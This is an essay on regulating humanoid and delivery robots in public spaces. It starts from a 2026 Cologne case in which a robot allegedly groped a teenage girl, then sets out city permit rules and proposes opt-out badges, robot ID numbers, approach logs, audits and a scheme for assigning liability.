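Shortly before midnight on 10 October, a 16-year-old girl was standing with two friends outside a fast-food restaurant. A humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall came up behind her, allegedly touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements. Police believe that the robot's owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion filmed, live-streamed and commented on the incident (Schebitz, *Roboter belästigt 16-Jährige*, 2026). Officers found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it along with both young men's phones. Police were treating both as suspects but had not charged them, according to *Police confiscate robot that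 groped 16-year-old girl* (ABC News, 2026). The investigation was still open on 18 October.

People don't need a badge or a registry to refuse being touched like this. The case matters for opt-out rules because enforcers trying to punish a robot's operator for ignoring a refusal will face the same questions about who did what.

### What the Cologne police had to establish

The police first had to work out what happened. One of the streamers posted a short clip on TikTok and said the robot had dodged a man and walked into a girl by accident. *Ermittlungen in Köln* (Knauth, 2026) reports that longer videos show the robot making sexual movements after the collision. The girl says the robot touched her on purpose.

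Investigators were also examining whether somebody had steered the robot live or programmed its movements beforehand. Its maker advertises the robot, which costs about €5,000, as acting on its own, but an owner can also teach it movements by demonstrating them. A collision could easily be an accident. The sexual gestures are harder to explain that way, although whoever taught them to the robot may not have meant it to perform them against a stranger. In some videos, one of the young men shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes these gestures, which could mean that he had lost control of it or that he was performing for an audience.

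The police were investigating a suspected insult of a sexual nature. Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, said in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter?* (2026) that sexual harassment was also possible if the girl's account was right. German law punishes both offences only if the offender acted intentionally, so an owner who carelessly let a self-directed robot loose in a crowd might have committed neither, even though the girl's experience would have been the same. Criminal lawyers and ethicists who discussed the case agreed that the machine was not to blame, according to Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026).

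The police had unusually good evidence for answering these questions. The suspects were standing next to the robot, their phones might show whether they had sent it commands, and they had apparently broadcast the scene themselves. The police would have lacked most of this evidence if the driver had been somewhere else. Wessling (2021) notes in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* that the pink delivery robots Tiny Mile ran in Toronto from 2020 had human drivers miles away. Police who seized one would have had nobody to question and would have needed the company's records to learn who was driving. If the robot had chosen its own path, there might have been no driver, and the best evidence would have been software that only the operator or the maker could interpret.

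### Humanoids in New York and Poland

Other humanoids have drawn crowds without anyone alleging a crime. One stopped pedestrians in Manhattan in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026), several weeks before Futurist appeared on Fifth Avenue. It isn't clear which New York rules, if any, cover a humanoid that walks around talking to people. Moe and Andrews write in Issues in Science and Technology that current right-of-way law assumes humans, or machines that humans operate. They see no existing answer to how a robot should yield to pedestrians.

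In March 2026 a humanoid robot named Edward Warchocki walked around Warsaw and Poznań, posed for photos with strangers and tried to enter a science museum without a ticket. Later that month it gave a speech in the Polish parliament. *Why No Country Has a Law for the Robot*, an unsigned blog post from Robots In Life, describes the people and companies involved. One man bought the robot, another built its conversation software, and somebody steered it with a joystick. The Chinese company Unitree made the robot and its built-in software, and an undisclosed provider supplied the language model.

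The post overstates its evidence when it concludes that no law applied to the robot. It says the GDPR covers a robot that films people, and its main objection is that nobody enforced the regulation. But the post is right that it can be hard to tell who was in charge. A passer-by who told Edward to leave her alone might have been talking to the language model, while the person with the joystick decided whether the robot walked away.

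### What cities require of robots

Most city rules so far concern delivery robots, because these were the first to arrive in large numbers. The rules differ a good deal:

| Place | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | About 5 mph, 150 pounds, no more than 12 robots at first, insurance | Open to applications in 2026 |
| Toronto's proposed pilot | 10 km/h, operator's name and contact details on the robot, insurance, yielding to pedestrians | The city chose a ban instead |
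| Los Angeles | Speed limits, weight caps, accessible signs, data sharing | Rules published |
| San Mateo County, California | Paid permits for commercial humanoids | Supervisors ordered a draft in August 2026 |

The City of Boston sets out its terms in *Sidewalk delivery robots*, where it also asks companies to keep robots away from parades and road races, take extra care near schools and homes for older people, and remove robots when the transport department tells them to. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have gone further and banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. San Francisco banned them from most pavements in December 2017 and approved its first permit for testing deliveries in 2019.

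In December 2021, Toronto's council considered a ban covering any machine that runs on something other than muscle power, is automated or remote-controlled, and carries no passengers. That description fits both a delivery robot and a humanoid selling umbrellas. The proposed fine was only C$150.

Chicago has the most informative complaint figures, though they come from opponents of the programme. About 4,300 people signed the petition against it, and more than a quarter of them also submitted incident reports. The more than 1,000 reports include collisions, injuries, and robots that blocked wheelchairs or pushchairs. That many reports show that the problems weren't isolated, but they can't be used to work out how often deliveries go wrong, because nobody has compared them with the number of trips, and people who have had a bad encounter are more likely to sign. In February 2026 an alderman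 in one of the 14 pilot neighbourhoods announced that he would block further expansion there.

San Mateo County's resolution comes closest to covering a robot that approaches people, because it concerns humanoids in commercial use, including customer service. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote it, wants permits that track where companies deploy the robots, so that the county can study job losses, fires and other risks. Permit fees would help pay for responding to lithium-ion battery fires. But Mueller stressed that he did not intend to prohibit the technology or "even put guardrails on it", according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. The resolution only directs county staff to draft an ordinance, which the supervisors would still have to pass before anyone needed a permit.

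Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids are good at walking but poor at motor skills, and that engineers are at least ten years away from robots that can do practical tasks. Robots could approach pedestrians before they can clean or cook, because walking up to someone and starting to talk doesn't require skilful hands.

None of these rules, as published or reported, lets an individual refuse contact. The requirement to yield to pedestrians comes closest, but a robot can give way to a woman and still talk to her as she passes. The draft international standard ISO 4448, which covers how robots behave on pavements, has a similar limit. It includes rules for standing aside and keeping a "shy distance" from people, but these don't cover conversation. The standard has no direct legal force in the United States, but a city could require compliance as a condition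 of a permit and add a duty to respect refusals.

A second gap is that these schemes mostly regulate businesses. The robot in Cologne belonged to a 16-year-old, and Edward's creators described their project as a kind of joke, so a permit that only companies need would not have covered either one. A rule about refusals should therefore apply to anyone who takes a robot into a public place and lets it approach people, whether or not they are selling something.

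### A number, a signal and a log

Suppose a woman wearing a refusal badge is stopped by a robot that offers her a discount. She says no, walks on and wants to complain. Under a working system, the complaint would go like this:

1. She notes the number on the robot and reports it to the city with the time and place.
2. The city looks up the operator in its register of robots.
3. The operator must hand over the robot's log for those few minutes.
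4. An official checks whether the robot recognised her badge, and who or what decided to approach her.
5. The city dismisses the complaint, warns or fines the operator, or suspends its permit.

The number has to be legible after the robot has moved away. British drivers must be able to read a number plate, with characters 79 millimetres high, from 20 metres. At the same proportions, characters four centimetres high would be readable from ten metres. Five would be about 15 centimetres wide, which fits on the chest and back of a robot the size of the one in Cologne. However, that robot was wearing a white tank top and black sweatpants, which might have hidden a number on its body, so the rule would have to forbid covering the number with clothes.

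Some people can't read a number, and others will be too startled to try, so a robot could also broadcast its identity by radio. American drones already have to do this under a federal rule that Moe and Andrews compare to a "digital license plate". A drone transmits an identifying number, its position and usually the position of its controls or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the owner.

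A street robot could send a similar signal that includes whether a human is steering it at that moment. In Cologne, a record of that signal would have helped considerably to answer the police's main question. The robot's control software would have to generate the signal, because it would be less useful if the operator could set it to "automatic".

The log is the most important of these records, because a robot's number identifies it but doesn't show what it did. For each approach, the log would need to record the time and place, who spoke first, whether the robot detected a refusal, when it stopped talking, and whether software or a person chose the target. If a person was steering the robot, the log should also record that person's staff number.

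An operator could leave incriminating entries out of its logs. If it had to send the city a hash of each day's log, the city could detect later edits, but not approaches the robot never recorded. To catch those, the city could send out testers wearing badges and compare their notes with the logs. If a robot ignores 5% of badges at random, testers who pass it 59 times would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. France checked on leaflet distributors in a similar way, with test letterboxes.

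People also need to be able to reach someone who can handle a complaint. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road nearly 1,600 times. Emergency dispatchers struggled to reach the company to find out where the cars were, and one waited on hold for almost an hour. If dispatchers have that much trouble, a pedestrian complaining about a sales pitch will probably give up. Moe and Andrews recommend a single point of contact in city government for incidents with robots. This would be better than a separate number for each operator, because the city would see when many people had complained about the same fleet.

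Finally, the city needs a penalty that costs the operator more than ignoring refusals earns. If a sales robot approaches 300 people a day, one in 50 responds and each response is worth $50, the robot brings in $300 a day. A fine the size of Toronto's would be less than that. Suspending a fleet of 12 such robots for a month would cost the operator about $108,000 in lost sales. The city also wouldn't have to estimate how much harm each interruption did, which took years of argument in the Dish Network case. And like the American regulators who cut off phone companies, it wouldn't have to collect any money. It would still need to catch operators who carried on without a permit, but seizing a robot is much easier than tracing a spoofed call.

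### Owner, driver or maker?

A pedestrian bothered by a robot can't be expected to work out whether the fault lies with its owner, a remote driver or a programmer in another country. She should be able to hold one party responsible, and the best candidate is the operator, who put the robot on that street and decided what it was for. The operator can also choose its suppliers, train its drivers and buy insurance. If somebody else caused the problem, the operator can recover its costs from them.

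| What went wrong | Who answers first | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A remote driver steers the robot at a badge wearer | Operator | The driver, or the firm that supplied the driver |
| The operator makes the badge detector less sensitive | Operator | Nobody |
| A software update stops the detector from working | Operator | Maker |
| A hacker takes control | The hacker, if found | An operator or maker that left the robot insecure |

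Courts similarly held Dish Network responsible for its retailers' calls.

Fining an operator seems unfair if it bought a robot with a certified badge detector and installed every update. A careful operator should be able to defend itself by showing that it tested the detector and stopped using it once complaints revealed a fault. The pedestrian would then get no satisfaction for that one interruption, which is tolerable as long as somebody repairs the software.

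Often only the maker can correct the fault that causes a robot to ignore a refusal. If an update stops 5,000 robots from recognizing opt-out badges, fining their 300 operators is a slow way to get the maker to act, and some operators may not even know about the fault. A regulator should be able to order the maker to correct the software and to stop selling the robot until it has. Ordinary product liability won't achieve this. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products counts software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove that the maker was careless, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not an interruption on the way to work.

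A remote driver who deliberately chases somebody should be personally liable too, as a human canvasser would be. Holding a driver personally liable for an honest mistake would be harsh, particularly if the employer had told the driver to watch several robots at once through narrow camera views. The log would usually show whether the driver acted deliberately.

Private owners pose a different problem because some, such as teenagers, may have no insurance and little money. A city could require every robot that approaches people in public to have a registered adult operator and liability insurance. This would be a nuisance for hobbyists, but many places already have similar requirements for moped riders.

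### What the logs would reveal

Keeping video is the easiest way to prove that a robot ignored a badge, but it can also create a record of where people went. A robot that passes 2,000 people a day and approaches 300 of them would also store pictures of the 1,700 it didn't approach. Chicago residents already object to the "massive and growing" collection of data by delivery robots. Boston wants companies to avoid collecting information that identifies residents, so requiring robots to keep video would conflict with the city's own standards.

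A written log avoids most of this. The entry for the woman with the badge might record that at 8:42 a robot began speaking to an adult outside a particular shop, detected a badge two seconds later and stopped after another four. It doesn't need her face, her name or a number for her phone. She can find the entry because she knows when and where it happened, but a stranger reading it would usually learn nothing about her. The time and place might still identify her on an empty street late at night, so the city should not publish individual entries.

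A written log, however, records only what the software detected. If the robot never detected the badge, the entry will show an ordinary approach, and the woman will have only her own account to dispute it. The operator could keep a few seconds of video from each approach, with bystanders blurred, and delete it after a week unless somebody complains. Recording the 300 people the robot addressed is reasonable, since they have the most to gain from the evidence. The video would do little for someone who waits a month to complain, but this seems acceptable for a minor interruption. A person who has been touched or followed is likely to report it sooner, as in Cologne, where the police received a call at 12:20 that night.

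Identifying a robot's owner can also reduce the owner's privacy. Toronto's pilot would have put the operator's name and contact details on each robot. That works for a company, but a private owner could face harassment at home after a video angers people. An ID number that only officials can trace would protect the owner and still let a pedestrian complain.

### Cost and the patchwork of local rules

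Every requirement costs operators money, but the amounts vary enormously. A printed number costs almost nothing. Log storage costs little too. If each entry takes 500 characters, a robot that makes 300 approaches a day produces around 50 megabytes of logs a year, about as much as a minute or two of high-definition video. Handling complaints takes staff time. If one approach in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and an employee on $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on each, the cost is $3 per robot per day. An operator that finds complaint handling expensive is probably getting far more complaints than that, and should have to pay for them.

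Requiring a human supervisor on site would give pedestrians someone to complain to in person and police someone to question. But a supervisor paid $30 an hour would raise the cost of running a robot from about $16 an hour to $46, which is more than a human canvasser costs. If one person watched five robots, the hourly cost per robot would be $22. A city could reasonably require on-site supervision during a trial and drop it for operators with a good record. It shouldn't expect too much from supervision, though, because two people were right beside the robot in Cologne.

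The objection about conflicting local rules is stronger. In 2021 a delivery robot could travel at 10 mph on pavements in Virginia and 12 mph in Pennsylvania, where the law treats it as a pedestrian. Boston now wants a limit of about 5 mph, and Knoxville doesn't allow such robots. A company that works in 30 cities might need 30 permits, which would be hardest for small companies. Tiny Mile took its robots off Toronto's streets before the council had voted, saying it wanted time to work with officials and disability groups.

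Different speed limits are a modest burden, since a robot that knows where it is can look up the local limit, but different badges would seriously burden both makers and wearers. If Boston used a red square and Chicago a black circle, a visitor from one city couldn't use their badge to refuse robots in the other. States or standards bodies should therefore settle the badge, the format of the number and the contents of the log, while cities decide how many robots to allow and where. Moe and Andrews also urge cities to publish their permit conditions and incident data so that other cities can build on them. That would help operators too, because they could design a robot to meet the strictest common rules instead of learning each city's demands separately.
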